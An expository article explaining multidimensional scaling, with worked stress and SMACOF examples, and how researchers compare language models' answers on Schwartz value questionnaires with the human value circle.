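# Multidimensional scaling and unfolding for comparing the value structures of humans and language models

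## The human value circle and the question put to language models

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a statistical method that turns a table of similarities into a map. It places similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart, which makes patterns in the table easier to see. Unfolding is a related method that maps both the respondents and the items they rated, placing each respondent closest to the items they rated highest.

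Psychologists use MDS to study human values, the broad goals people live by, such as security or independence. When they map people's answers to a values questionnaire, the values form a circle, in much the same order in almost every country studied. In the past few years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and mapped the answers to see whether the same circle appears.

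### Ten values, or nineteen

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published the theory in 1992. He defines a value as a goal that a person holds across situations and uses to guide choices and judgments. Wanting to succeed in tennis and everywhere else is a value, which belongs under achievement, but wanting to win a particular tennis match is too specific to be one. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives the values from three needs present in every human society: people have to stay alive, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups going. Because these needs are universal, he expects people in every culture to recognize the values.

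The original theory has ten values. The table lists them in their order around the circle, where the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Narrower values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards of competence | Undivided |
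| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Tradition | Keeping up the customs of one's culture or religion | Undivided |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Nature; concern; tolerance |
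| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |

The refined theory, which Schwartz and colleagues published in 2012, has 19 values. Seventeen of them are in the right-hand column, counting the undivided ones. The other two are new. Face, the wish to keep up one's public image and avoid humiliation, sits between power and security, and humility sits between conformity and universalism. The change from ten values to 19 is not drastic, because Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum in which each value shades into the next, like colours on a colour wheel. A researcher can divide it into as many values as the purpose requires.

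In the circle, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism is on the border between openness and self-enhancement, though researchers mostly group it with openness. In a blog post, Schwartz (2022) writes that people nearly everywhere experience conflicts between values, such as power and universalism or tradition and hedonism.

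The theory fixes the order of the values but assumes nothing about the distances between them. Drawings of the circle usually space the values evenly for convenience. Many drawings of the ten-value version, including the original, also swap universalism and benevolence, so that universalism sits next to self-direction. When someone reports that a map "reproduces the circle", it is therefore worth checking which order of values they mean.

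### The questionnaires

Schwartz developed four questionnaires that recur in this literature. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth". Respondents pick the terms that matter most and least to them, then rate how important the rest are as guiding principles in their lives. This method works only for people who have already put their values into words, and it worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling.

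The three versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) avoid the problem by describing people, without ever using the word "value". An item for conformity reads, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." Respondents rate how much this person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Only two of the six answers express dissimilarity, because most people find most values at least somewhat appealing and finer distinctions are needed among degrees of similarity.

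| Questionnaire | Items | Form of an item | Time needed | Mean reliability (ten values) | Samples separating all ten values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | Abstract term | 10–20 min | .61 | 30% |
| PVQ40 | 40 | Two-sentence portrait | 4–8 min | .64 | 44% |
| PVQ21 | 21 | Two-sentence portrait | 2–5 min | .57 | 79% |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | One-sentence portrait | 4–8 min | .77 | 80% |

The figures come from Schwartz. Reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items for one value agree more closely. The last column gives the share of samples in which the items for each of the ten values occupied their own region of an MDS map. Large samples from rich countries separate the values better whatever the questionnaire, which helps explain why the PVQ21 has a surprisingly good result for such a short questionnaire. Its samples all came from the European Social Survey, with more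 than 1,000 respondents each in fairly rich countries, while most samples for the other three questionnaires had 150 to 300 respondents.

The PVQ-RR was built to measure the 19 values, with three items for each. It is the most useful version for comparing models with people because the best human reference data were collected with it. Some of its scales are weak, particularly humility, which has a mean alpha of only .47 across countries. Humility's position on any one map is therefore less trustworthy than that of benevolence, for example.

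### From motives to a map

Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, use a workplace example to explain why the ratings form a circle. An employee's superior asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but goes against self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. An employee who cares a great deal about both conformity and self-direction will feel torn whenever this happens, and over the years will tend to resolve the conflict by caring less about one of them. An employee who cares about conformity and security has no such conflict, because complying satisfies both.

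The conflict comes from what the values lead people to do and has little to do with what the words mean. Bardi and colleagues point out that "freedom" and "obedient", two SVS items from opposite sides of the circle, are not antonyms. They also tested the idea by following people over time in four studies that differed in country, language and stage of life. When a value became more important to a person, compatible values tended to rise slightly with it and conflicting values tended to fall.

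Across many people, this shows up in the correlations between values. People who rate conformity above average mostly rate security above average too, and self-direction below average. But some people rate everything generously, which pushes all the correlations up, so in raw ratings even conflicting values can correlate positively, though less strongly than compatible ones. Researchers who want to draw a map therefore usually subtract each respondent's mean rating from all of that respondent's ratings, which is called centring. The centred ratings show how important each value is relative to the same person's other values, and conflicting values then tend to correlate negatively.

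Stimulation correlates highly with hedonism, less with achievement and still less with power. Its correlations are lowest further round the circle, somewhere among the conservation values, and then rise through benevolence and universalism until they are high again at self-direction. The correlations of every other value fall and rise in the same way. If a high correlation is to mean a short distance, the values can't be placed along a straight line, because stimulation and self-direction would be at opposite ends despite being highly correlated. Placing the values in a ring on a flat map keeps those two close together. MDS should therefore produce a circle from a table of correlations with this pattern, even though nothing in the method specifies one.

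The same logic applies to variables other than values. In Schwartz's example, religiosity correlates most positively with tradition, and the correlation falls in both directions around the circle to its minimum at hedonism.

All of this concerns differences between people. There are separate tests for whether a single person's ratings also rise and fall around the circle.

### Reference data from 49 cultural groups

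*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) provides the main human benchmark for the 19 values. It combines PVQ-RR answers that researchers around the world collected from 53,472 people in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. The groups ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States. Most were convenience samples, and in many the average respondent was in their early twenties, so the benchmark is not a representative sample of humanity.

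Schwartz and Cieciuch centred the ratings, pooled the correlations with equal weight for each group, and made a two-dimensional map. The 19 values fell around a ring in exactly the predicted order. Values of the same higher-order type bunched together somewhat, and tradition lay a little outside the ring. Societal security lay a little inside the ring because it correlated more positively with the universalism values than its position would suggest, presumably since both involve concern for society at large.

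The two oppositions run diagonally on this map, not along its axes. Openness to change (upper right) is opposite conservation (lower left), and self-enhancement (lower right) is opposite self-transcendence (upper left). The horizontal axis separates values with a social focus from values with a personal one, and the vertical axis separates growth from self-protection.

They then made a separate map for each group, rotated it to match the pooled map as closely as possible, and measured the agreement on each axis with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match. On the horizontal axis, all 49 groups passed .90, the usual threshold for calling two structures alike. On the vertical axis, 40 groups passed it, and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) fell below .85, the level below which two structures are conventionally called different. Agreement on the vertical axis also tended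 to be higher in more developed countries, with a correlation of .48 between the congruence coefficient and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Human populations do not all match the pooled map perfectly, so it would be odd to require a language model to match it better than they do.

The results look slightly better than they should because each group was compared with an average of the same 49 groups. The effect is small, since no group contributes more than a forty-ninth of the weight. Schwartz and Cieciuch chose this average over an ideal circle with equal spacing because the theory gives no reason to expect equal spacing, which seems right.

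Later work with the questionnaire supports this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave a Chinese version to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured the 19 values consistently.

The 49-group study's results are public, so anyone who has a language model's answers to the PVQ-RR can compare them with the human results. The pooled correlation matrix is in the article's supplement, and the coordinates of the pooled map and all 49 group maps are on the Open Science Framework, an online archive for research materials.

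### Priorities and structure

Values can be compared by their priorities or by their structure, which are easily confused. Priorities are the ranking of values by average importance. The 49 groups broadly agree on this ranking: benevolence and self-direction are at the top, tradition is near the bottom, and the two power values are last. (Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against comparing the averages between groups, because their tests could not establish that the groups use the rating scale in the same way.) Structure is how the importance of one value varies with the importance of another. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, call these the first-order and second-order statistics of values, respectively.

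The first does not determine the second, as an invented example shows. Suppose two groups rate four values on the six-point scale, and in each group half the members answer one way and half another.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first half | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Group A, second half | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Group A, mean** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **2** |
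| Group B, first half | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Group B, second half | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Group B, mean** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The averages are identical, and so is the ranking. Even the spread of answers to each value is the same. But in group A the people who care most about benevolence also care most about universalism and least about power, as the theory predicts. In group B the people who care most about benevolence are the ones who care most about power, and universalism goes with achievement. A map of group A would put benevolence next to universalism, and a map of group B would put it next to power. (Every respondent's mean is 3.5, so centring would change none of this.)

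Conversely, subtracting three points from every benevolence rating in group A and adding three to every power rating leaves all the correlations unchanged. But power now ranks first and benevolence last, which is about as far from the usual human ranking as is possible with four values.

A model that ranks benevolence first and power last matches people's priorities, but its values may still have nothing like the same structure of correlations. Rozen and colleagues consider this structure more informative than the ranking because it bears on whether the answers within one conversation could have come from one person. A person may well rate dominance over others highly, but is then unlikely to rate benevolence highly too. In their study of six models, the ranking was easier to reproduce than the correlations.

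One set of answers is enough to rank the values, but finding their structure requires correlations, which can be calculated only if respondents differ from one another. A model that fills in the questionnaire identically 300 times therefore yields a ranking but no correlations. If a model's answers do vary, will the values fall into the human order, and would that order come from something in the model or only from the prompt and the wording of the questionnaire?

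## Getting data from a model that can be mapped

Schwartz and Cieciuch drew the human circle from a table in which each row is a different person. A language model is a single system, so a researcher who wants a similar table has to decide what each row will represent. That choice determines what the map describes.

### What counts as a respondent

The simplest option is to give one model the same questionnaire many times. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero it always picks the most likely word, so its answers hardly change between runs, but at higher settings they vary. Nothing about the respondent differs between runs, so the correlations show only which answers happen to vary together. The closest human equivalent is one person filling in the questionnaire on many different days, and the published human circle is not based on that kind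 of data. Rozen and colleagues found that models without a persona tended either to vary very little or to answer the three items for a single value inconsistently.

Giving the model different personas can make the rows vary more. Rozen and colleagues tried four kinds: a title and surname; an age, gender, occupation and hobby; a short character sketch the model wrote itself; and value anchoring, in which the prompt tells the model to answer as a person who holds one named value. They took the anchors, such as "obeying all rules and laws", from a different values questionnaire, so the prompt did not repeat the items the model had to rate.

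A table of personas shows what a model predicts about different kinds of people. With value anchoring, the prompt mentions one value and the model has to fill in the other 18. If the answers form a circle, the model has learned how people's values relate to each other. But this doesn't show which values guide the model when it has no assigned persona.

Invented personas may also combine values in ways that real people rarely do. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) avoids this by taking its profiles from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who had filled in the 57-item PVQ. The study then kept 152 profiles, eight for each value, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. This is a sensible way to save money when testing personalized models, but the full 959 would be better for a map, because selecting extreme profiles changes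 the correlations.

It is also worth checking that the model has adopted the persona. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) used cultural personas for another purpose, but included such a check. It gave the models the Schwartz Value Survey under the same persona prompts as the main experiment, to see whether the answers fitted the intended cultures.

Finally, each row can be a whole model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in one space of ten Schwartz values. This shows which people a model resembles. A map of the correlations across models would instead show how values vary among the systems companies have built, but it is difficult to find enough models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang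 and colleagues, 2025) used 33, but seven were different sizes of Qwen1.5 and four were versions of Tulu 2, so there were fewer than 33 independent cases.

Ye and colleagues worked around this by combining each model with 21 prompts (a default one and 20 value anchors), which made 693 respondents. However, this mixes differences between models with differences between prompts. Suppose newer models rate both universalism and societal security higher than older ones do. The two values would then correlate positively in the pooled table even if they were unrelated across the prompts within each model. Subtracting each model's average for each value before pooling would remove this problem, as would mapping each model separately.

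| Row of the table | Why rows differ | What a map of the rows can show |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a model | Chance in the choice of words | Whether answers drift together when only chance changes them |
| A persona | The description in the prompt | Whether the model predicts how people's values go together |
| A whole model | Training and design | How values vary across existing models |

The persona table is the closest to the human one, since its rows are at least supposed to be different people.

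### When the answers do not vary

The correlation between two values is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If a model gives one of the values the same rating in every row of the data, that value's standard deviation and the covariance are both zero, so the correlation is 0/0, which is undefined. A constant value therefore leaves its row and column of the correlation matrix empty, and if every value is constant, the matrix has no correlations to map.

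Rozen and colleagues could not calculate the correlations for Gemma 2 27B under the basic prompt at temperature 0 because some values had no variance. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking every time at both temperatures. Raising the temperature therefore doesn't always produce variation, although it did for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, whose rankings were identical only at 0.

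When the rankings are identical, Zheng and colleagues treat the value structure as undefined and give it no score. This is right, because identical rankings show only priorities.

Answers that barely vary are more dangerous than answers that never vary, because the software reports no error. Suppose 299 of 300 runs are identical and the remaining run rates five values differently. Every correlation among those five values is then exactly +1 or −1, and all of them come from that one run. Something similar can happen when half the runs use the male form of the questionnaire and half the female form, as in Rozen and colleagues' study. If a model answered each form the same way every time, the data would contain only two different rows, and every correlation that can be computed would again be +1 or −1. A published map should therefore include the variance of each value.

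### Giving the questionnaire

#### Wording

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. Zheng and colleagues paraphrased their instructions to GPT-5.1, ran each version three times and compared the average rankings. The correlation between versions was only .10 at temperature 0 and .30 at temperature 0.7.

Some of this is ordinary noise, since two runs with the same wording correlated at only about .48. Averaging over three runs removes part of that noise. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, two such averages should correlate at about .74 if the wording made no difference. The paraphrases lowered the correlation much more than chance would explain, at least for this model and this task. A researcher should therefore use several wordings and check that the map stays similar across them.

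The exact prompts are worth publishing too, so that other people can find mistakes in them. In Rozen and colleagues' list of anchors, for example, the descriptions of the two power values are swapped. This does not affect their maps, which depend only on the questionnaire answers.

#### All items at once, or one by one

When all 57 items are in one prompt, the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, as a person's can on a paper questionnaire. The opposite extreme is to put each item into a fresh conversation. With repeated runs of a single prompt, the answers to different items are then independent random draws, so their true correlation is zero and any pattern on the map is noise. With personas, the method can still work because each persona's description influences all of its answers.

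Rozen and colleagues compared a single prompt with asking the items in sequence, using two Llama models. Neither method was consistently better. For the larger model, asking in sequence brought the map closer to the human one with generated personas but moved it further away with surnames. For three of the four prompts, the published results of sequential asking are identical at both temperatures in both models, which is odd, so they warrant some caution. Asking in sequence costs more with commercial models, so a single prompt seems a reasonable default.

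#### Ratings or forced ranking

A forced ranking prevents a model from rating nearly every portrait 5 or 6. In Zheng and colleagues' study, each model ranked the 140 statements by priority. A program then sorted them into nine columns of fixed size, with eight statements each in the top and bottom columns and 28 in the middle one. The 35 people who served as the human reference filled the same columns by hand.

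The drawback is that one statement can now rise only if another falls. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples with matched personality tests, found that forced-choice scores correlate less with one another than ratings do, though the size of the difference varies considerably between tests. A map from a model's rankings should therefore not be compared with a map from people's ratings. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by giving people and models the same task, but the large human datasets for the 19 values consist of ratings.

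#### Number of runs

Rozen and colleagues used 300 runs for each prompt and temperature, and Zheng and colleagues used ten. More independent runs give more precise correlations between values. If two values are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of independent rows.

| Independent rows | Standard error of a correlation near zero |
|---|---|
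| 10 | .33 |
| 33 | .18 |
| 300 | .06 |
| 693 | .04 |

Ten rows are far too few for a map of 19 values, which depends on 171 correlations. Zheng and colleagues call ten runs conservative because their scores for agreement with people varied little when they used only three or five. But a stable score does not imply a stable map, and many of their scores were low. They also say that three runs are too few to define the three-dimensional structure they use, which is hard to reconcile with reporting stable scores for three runs.

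The formula counts independent rows, but repeated runs are often not independent. Twenty anchors and two forms of the questionnaire make only 40 different prompts. At temperature zero, 300 runs of these prompts contain little more information than one run of each. Adding new personas is usually a better use of money than repeating old ones.

#### Refusals and unusable output

Models sometimes reply that they are AIs and have no preferences, or add text that a program can't turn into a table. Rozen and colleagues told the models not to explain their answers, which almost always produced clean scores. The exception was Gemma 2 27B with demographic personas at temperature zero, for which they report no result. Rankings need more checks, because a model may leave out a statement or list it twice. Zheng and colleagues automatically checked that every ranking contained each of the 140 statements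 exactly once.

Dropping failed answers is safe only if the failures occur at random. If a model refuses mainly when the persona cares about power, the remaining personas will differ less on power, and power's correlations with other values will shrink. Counting the failures for each persona and item would show whether this has happened.

### Values that no human questionnaire contains

The PVQ-RR covers 19 human values, so it can show how a model's answers on those values are related but can't reveal any other value that matters to models and that Schwartz had no reason to include. This limitation affects much of the field, since Schwartz's theory is the most widely used framework for studying values in models, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

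The alternative is to build the list of values from text that models have written. Psychologists have long used dictionaries this way, assuming that a language has words for the important differences between people. Biedma, Yi and colleagues applied the idea to models in *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), with a method called ValueLex. They asked models for words that represented their values, collected 745 different ones, and grouped them by how often they appeared in the same answers. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) describes three main dimensions in the result: competence (accuracy, efficiency), character (empathy, kindness) and integrity (fairness, transparency).

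Ye and colleagues object that direct questions elicit the values that a model's self-descriptions tend to promote. Using their measure of word similarity, they found that the ValueLex list lacked achievement, self-direction and hedonism. They also object that values named together in a list need not rise and fall together, and this seems to me the stronger objection in principle.

Their evidence for it is less convincing. They show that the co-occurrence figures mostly contradict Schwartz's circle, but this doesn't mean the method failed, because it was designed to find a non-human structure.

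Their own procedure has five steps:

1. They gathered model-written text from four existing collections, including the ValueLex words.
2. One language model extracted statements that expressed a value, and another named the value. This gave 1,183 different values.
3. They removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent of two similar values, which left 123.
4. They wrote one request for advice per value, usually involving a dilemma, and put all 123 to each of the 693 respondents. A further model scored the replies on every value.
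5. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, to group the values by their correlations.

The analysis found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. A statistical model placed all five factors around a circle.

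Most of these factors resemble parts of Schwartz's model of human values. Risk-taking correlated at −.78 with security and −.72 with conformity, much like the human opposition between openness and conservation. Social responsibility correlated at .65 with benevolence, and self-competence at .66 with achievement. Only rationality had no close counterpart, with no correlation above .47. It may be specific to models, though it could also reflect the neutral, evidence-citing style that companies train assistants to write in.

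Ye and colleagues report that their factors fit the data better than Schwartz's values do. On an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .90, their system reached .68, against .56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and .23 for his ten values. That is still a poor fit, and on another measure of misfit their system did slightly worse than both of Schwartz's groupings. The scoring is also a problem, since one model rated each reply on all 123 values, and "equity" and "equality" may correlate only because that model treats the words as near-synonyms.

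The main drawback of the new list is that it makes comparison with people harder. Nobody has a table of 53,000 human ratings of these 123 values, and two maps can be matched point by point only if they contain the same points. Researchers could give the new list to people, or measure the same models on both lists, as Ye and colleagues did to obtain the correlations above. The PVQ-RR remains the better choice for a direct comparison with the human circle.

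### Centring the ratings

Suppose two personas rate four values (6, 5, 5, 4) and (4, 3, 3, 2). Their means are 5 and 3, so centring turns both rows into (1, 0, 0, −1). The personas have the same relative priorities and differ only in that one gave higher ratings throughout.

*AI and My Values* (2026) specifies that centring the PVQ-RR means subtracting each respondent's mean over all 57 items. Each of the 19 values has three items, so a respondent's centred value scores add up to zero.

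Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that 76% to 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive in the raw ratings of six human samples. They also argue that a person's mean rating reflects more than a habit of agreeing. Among 54,673 Europeans, people with higher mean ratings were somewhat more likely to feel a sense of direction in life (a correlation of .22), perhaps because values guide them more. Each respondent's mean is therefore worth keeping in a separate column, but the map itself should use centred ratings because the human benchmark does.

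Centring has a side effect that follows from simple arithmetic. Call the centred scores c₁ to c_V, where V is the number of values. They add up to zero for every respondent, so their sum never varies:

Var(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_V) = 0

The variance of a sum equals all the separate variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. If every centred value has the same variance s², and r̄ is the average correlation between different values, this becomes:

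V s² + V(V − 1) r̄ s² = 0

r̄ = −1/(V − 1)

The average correlation is therefore −.11 for ten values and −.06 for 19, however respondents answer, even at random. To show that values conflict, opposite values must correlate much more negatively than this average, so a few slightly negative correlations are not evidence of conflict.

Centring does not create the circular order, however. For example, ten values spaced evenly round a circle might have equal variances and raw correlations that fall from .6 between neighbours to .1 between opposites, with an average of .4 (counting each value's correlation of 1 with itself). Centring changes each correlation r to (r − .4)/(1 − .4), so neighbours now correlate at .33 and opposites at −.50, but the correlations keep their order. With real data the variances and averages differ between values, so the order can shift a little, but Borg and Bardi found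 the circle with both raw and centred ratings.

The check for zero variance should come before centring, because centring can hide a lack of variation. If a model rates benevolence 6 in every run, its centred benevolence score is 6 minus that run's mean rating, which changes with the other answers. Benevolence then appears to vary and correlate with the other values, although the model's rating of it never changed.

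### From correlations to dissimilarities

MDS needs numbers that are small for similar values and large for different ones, which is the reverse of a correlation. A common conversion is:

d = √(2(1 − r))

A correlation of 1 becomes a dissimilarity of 0, a correlation of 0 becomes 1.41, and a correlation of −1 becomes 2. In the example above, neighbours are 1.15 apart and opposites are 1.73 apart.

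The formula comes from geometry. Each value's scores, standardized across respondents, can be treated as an arrow of length 1 with one coordinate per respondent. The squared distance between the tips of two such arrows is 1 + 1 − 2r, and d is the square root of that.

Some researchers use 1 − r instead. Both conversions put the pairs of values in the same order, so the choice matters only for versions of MDS that fit the sizes of the dissimilarities rather than just their order. With either conversion, squaring the correlations or dropping their minus signs would be a mistake, because a strong negative correlation would then count as a strong similarity and MDS would place opposite values close together.

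## Drawing the map: multidimensional scaling step by step

MDS represents each value as a point and searches for positions where the distances between points match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. A small invented example shows how this works and where it can go wrong.

A hypothetical example uses the four broad groups of values, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Neighbours correlate at 0 and opposites at −.6. (These are raw correlations, since centred ones would average about −.33.) The formula d = √(2(1 − r)) turns them into dissimilarities of 1.414 for neighbours and 1.789 for opposites.

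No flat drawing has exactly these distances. Four equal sides and two equal diagonals make a square, but a square with sides of 1.414 has diagonals of 2.000, and shrinking it until the diagonals are 1.789 reduces the sides to 1.265. Any flat map must therefore distort some of the distances, so the method needs a way to measure the distortion.

### Stress

The usual measure is Stress-1, which Joseph Kruskal introduced in 1964:

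Stress-1 = √( Σ(d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² )

Here i and j are two values, and both sums run over every pair once. The distance between their points on the map is dᵢⱼ. The disparity, d̂ᵢⱼ ("d-hat"), is the distance the pair ought to have. In the simplest case it is the dissimilarity, but some versions of MDS transform the dissimilarities first. Dividing by Σdᵢⱼ² stops the result from depending on the size of the map.

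A square with sides of length s has diagonals of length 1.414s. The squared errors therefore add up to 4(1.414 − s)² + 2(1.789 − 1.414s)², which is smallest when s is about 1.340. The diagonals are then about 1.894, so the neighbours are slightly too close together and the opposites slightly too far apart. The squared errors add up to 0.045 and the squared distances to 14.36, which gives a Stress-1 of about 0.056.

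A published Stress value is hard to interpret without its formula. Some programs leave out the square root, which turns 0.056 into 0.003. Kruskal's second formula divides by the squared differences between the distances and their mean, and gives 0.33 for the same four-point square. *Majorizing Stress Formula Two* (de Leeuw, 2024) adapts the standard algorithm to this formula. *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling* points out that even when the formula is known, a good value for four points may be poor for another number of points or another type of scaling.

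### Classical, metric and ordinal scaling

**Classical scaling** finds the points by algebra, without minimizing Stress. It has three steps:

1. Square the dissimilarities. In the example they become 2.0 for neighbours and 3.2 for opposites, with zeros on the diagonal of the table.
2. Double-centre the table: subtract each row's mean and each column's mean, add back the overall mean, and multiply by −½. All these means are 1.8 here, so the diagonal entries become 0.9, the neighbours −0.1 and the opposites −0.7.
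3. Find the eigenvectors of the new table, which are the independent directions in which the points spread out. The eigenvalues measure the spread in each direction. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one column of coordinates.

The eigenvalues in the example are 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0. Keeping the two largest gives a square whose diagonals, 1.789, are exact and whose sides, 1.265, are too short. When classical scaling drops dimensions from true distances, any error is an underestimate, because removing a dimension cannot lengthen a distance.

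When the dissimilarities are straight-line distances computed from a data table, classical scaling is identical to principal component analysis of that table. The formula √(2(1 − r)) produces distances of this kind. Groenen and Borg (2013), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, credit John Gower with discovering this equivalence in 1966.

**Metric MDS** minimizes Stress directly. Its strictest form, ratio MDS, multiplies each dissimilarity δ by a constant to get the disparity (d̂ = bδ), so a pair twice as dissimilar should be twice as far apart. Interval MDS also allows an added constant (d̂ = a + bδ).

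**Ordinal MDS** uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities. The disparities can be any numbers that never decrease as the dissimilarities increase. The program uses monotone regression to find the ones closest to the current distances, averaging distances that are in the wrong order.

For example, suppose a bad first map is a diamond in which openness and conservation are 2.000 apart, self-enhancement and self-transcendence are 1.000 apart, and each side is 1.118 long. The short diagonal is in the wrong order, because opposites should be at least as far apart as neighbours. Monotone regression averages it with the four sides, which gives all five pairs a disparity of 1.094, and leaves the long diagonal at 2.000. The ordinal Stress-1 is 0.033, compared with 0.319 when the diamond is measured against the actual dissimilarities.

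More freedom in transforming the data always makes a better fit possible, whether or not the map becomes more accurate. In *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022) scaled the correlations among eight items of an intelligence test and found a stress of 0.227 with ratio MDS, 0.080 with interval MDS and 0.015 with ordinal MDS.

Classical scaling has a single best solution that a computer finds immediately, so it is a good starting point for the other methods. Ordinal MDS makes sense when the sizes of the dissimilarities can't be trusted, or when their relation to distance is probably curved. Interval MDS is safer when there are few points. Groenen and Borg note that its maps often have fewer tight clumps than ordinal maps, and they consider metric maps easier to interpret robustly than "over-fitted" ordinal ones.

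Value researchers have nearly always used ordinal MDS, according to *The Choice of Initial Configurations in Multidimensional Scaling* (Borg and Mair, 2017). Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) also used it in a language-model study, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, to map the wording of the PVQ-RR. A new study could reasonably use ordinal MDS to match the earlier literature and interval MDS to check that the map doesn't depend on the extra freedom that ordinal MDS allows.

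### One round of the algorithm

No formula gives the map with the lowest Stress, so programs start with a rough map and improve it in small steps. The standard algorithm is SMACOF, short for "scaling by majorizing a complicated function". Each round has four parts:

1. Take the current points.
2. Measure the distances between them.
3. Apply the Guttman transform, which calculates a new position for every point.
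4. Move the points there, and stop if Stress has almost stopped falling.

When every pair counts equally, the Guttman transform is:

new xᵢ = (1/V) Σⱼ (d̂ᵢⱼ/dᵢⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

V is the number of values, xᵢ is the position of value i, and the sum runs over all the other values. The term xᵢ − xⱼ is an arrow from point j to point i. Multiplying it by d̂ᵢⱼ/dᵢⱼ keeps its direction but changes its length to d̂ᵢⱼ, the distance the pair should have. The new position of value i is the sum of these rescaled arrows divided by V.

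In the diamond, openness is at (1, 0), conservation at (−1, 0), self-enhancement at (0, 0.5) and self-transcendence at (0, −0.5). The arrow from conservation to openness is too long, and shortening it to a length of 1.789 gives (1.789, 0). The arrows to openness from the other two values are too short, and lengthening each to 1.414 gives (1.265, −0.632) and (1.265, 0.632). The three adjusted arrows add up to (4.319, 0), and dividing by four puts openness at (1.080, 0).

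Doing this for all four values, round after round, gives the following results for ratio MDS:

| Round | Openness to conservation | Self-enhancement to self-transcendence | Each side | Sum of squared errors | Stress-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.118 | 1.018 | .319 |
| 1 | 2.159 | 1.527 | 1.322 | 0.240 | .131 |
| 2 | 2.049 | 1.711 | 1.335 | 0.099 | .083 |
| 3 | 1.980 | 1.801 | 1.338 | 0.060 | .065 |
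| Limit | 1.894 | 1.894 | 1.340 | 0.045 | .056 |

The first round lengthens the long diagonal, which was already too long, because the four sides were much too short and lengthening them pushed all the points outwards. A round can make an individual distance worse in this way, but it can't increase the total error.

The reason is the "majorizing" in the algorithm's name. The sum of squared errors can be written as:

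Σ(d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² = Σd̂ᵢⱼ² + Σdᵢⱼ² − 2Σd̂ᵢⱼdᵢⱼ

The first term stays constant as the points move, and the second is a simple bowl-shaped function of the coordinates. Only the third is difficult, because each distance in it contains a square root. SMACOF replaces each of those distances with a simpler quantity, how far apart the two points are along the direction that currently joins them. This quantity never exceeds the full distance, and it equals the full distance at the current positions.

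The replacement therefore produces a function that is easier to minimize, is never below the true error, and equals it at the current map. The Guttman transform finds the map that minimizes this function. The true error at the new map is no higher than the function's value there, which is no higher than the error at the start of the round. Ordinal MDS adds a monotone regression to each round, which can't raise Stress either because it finds the best available disparities for the current distances.

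Most of the improvement comes in the early rounds, as in the table, but the last decimals can take a long time to settle. In *Convergence of SMACOF* (de Leeuw, 2024), a map of colours took 51 rounds and a three-dimensional map of nine Dutch political parties took 778, although de Leeuw calls the stopping rule "ridiculously" strict. He also notes that his original 1977 proof covers only the Stress values and doesn't rule out that the map keeps rotating while its Stress settles. Rotating every map to a standard position solves this problem without changing any distances.

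### Local minima

Because no step of SMACOF makes the map's fit worse, it can get stuck at a local minimum, a map that no small change improves, and miss a much better one.

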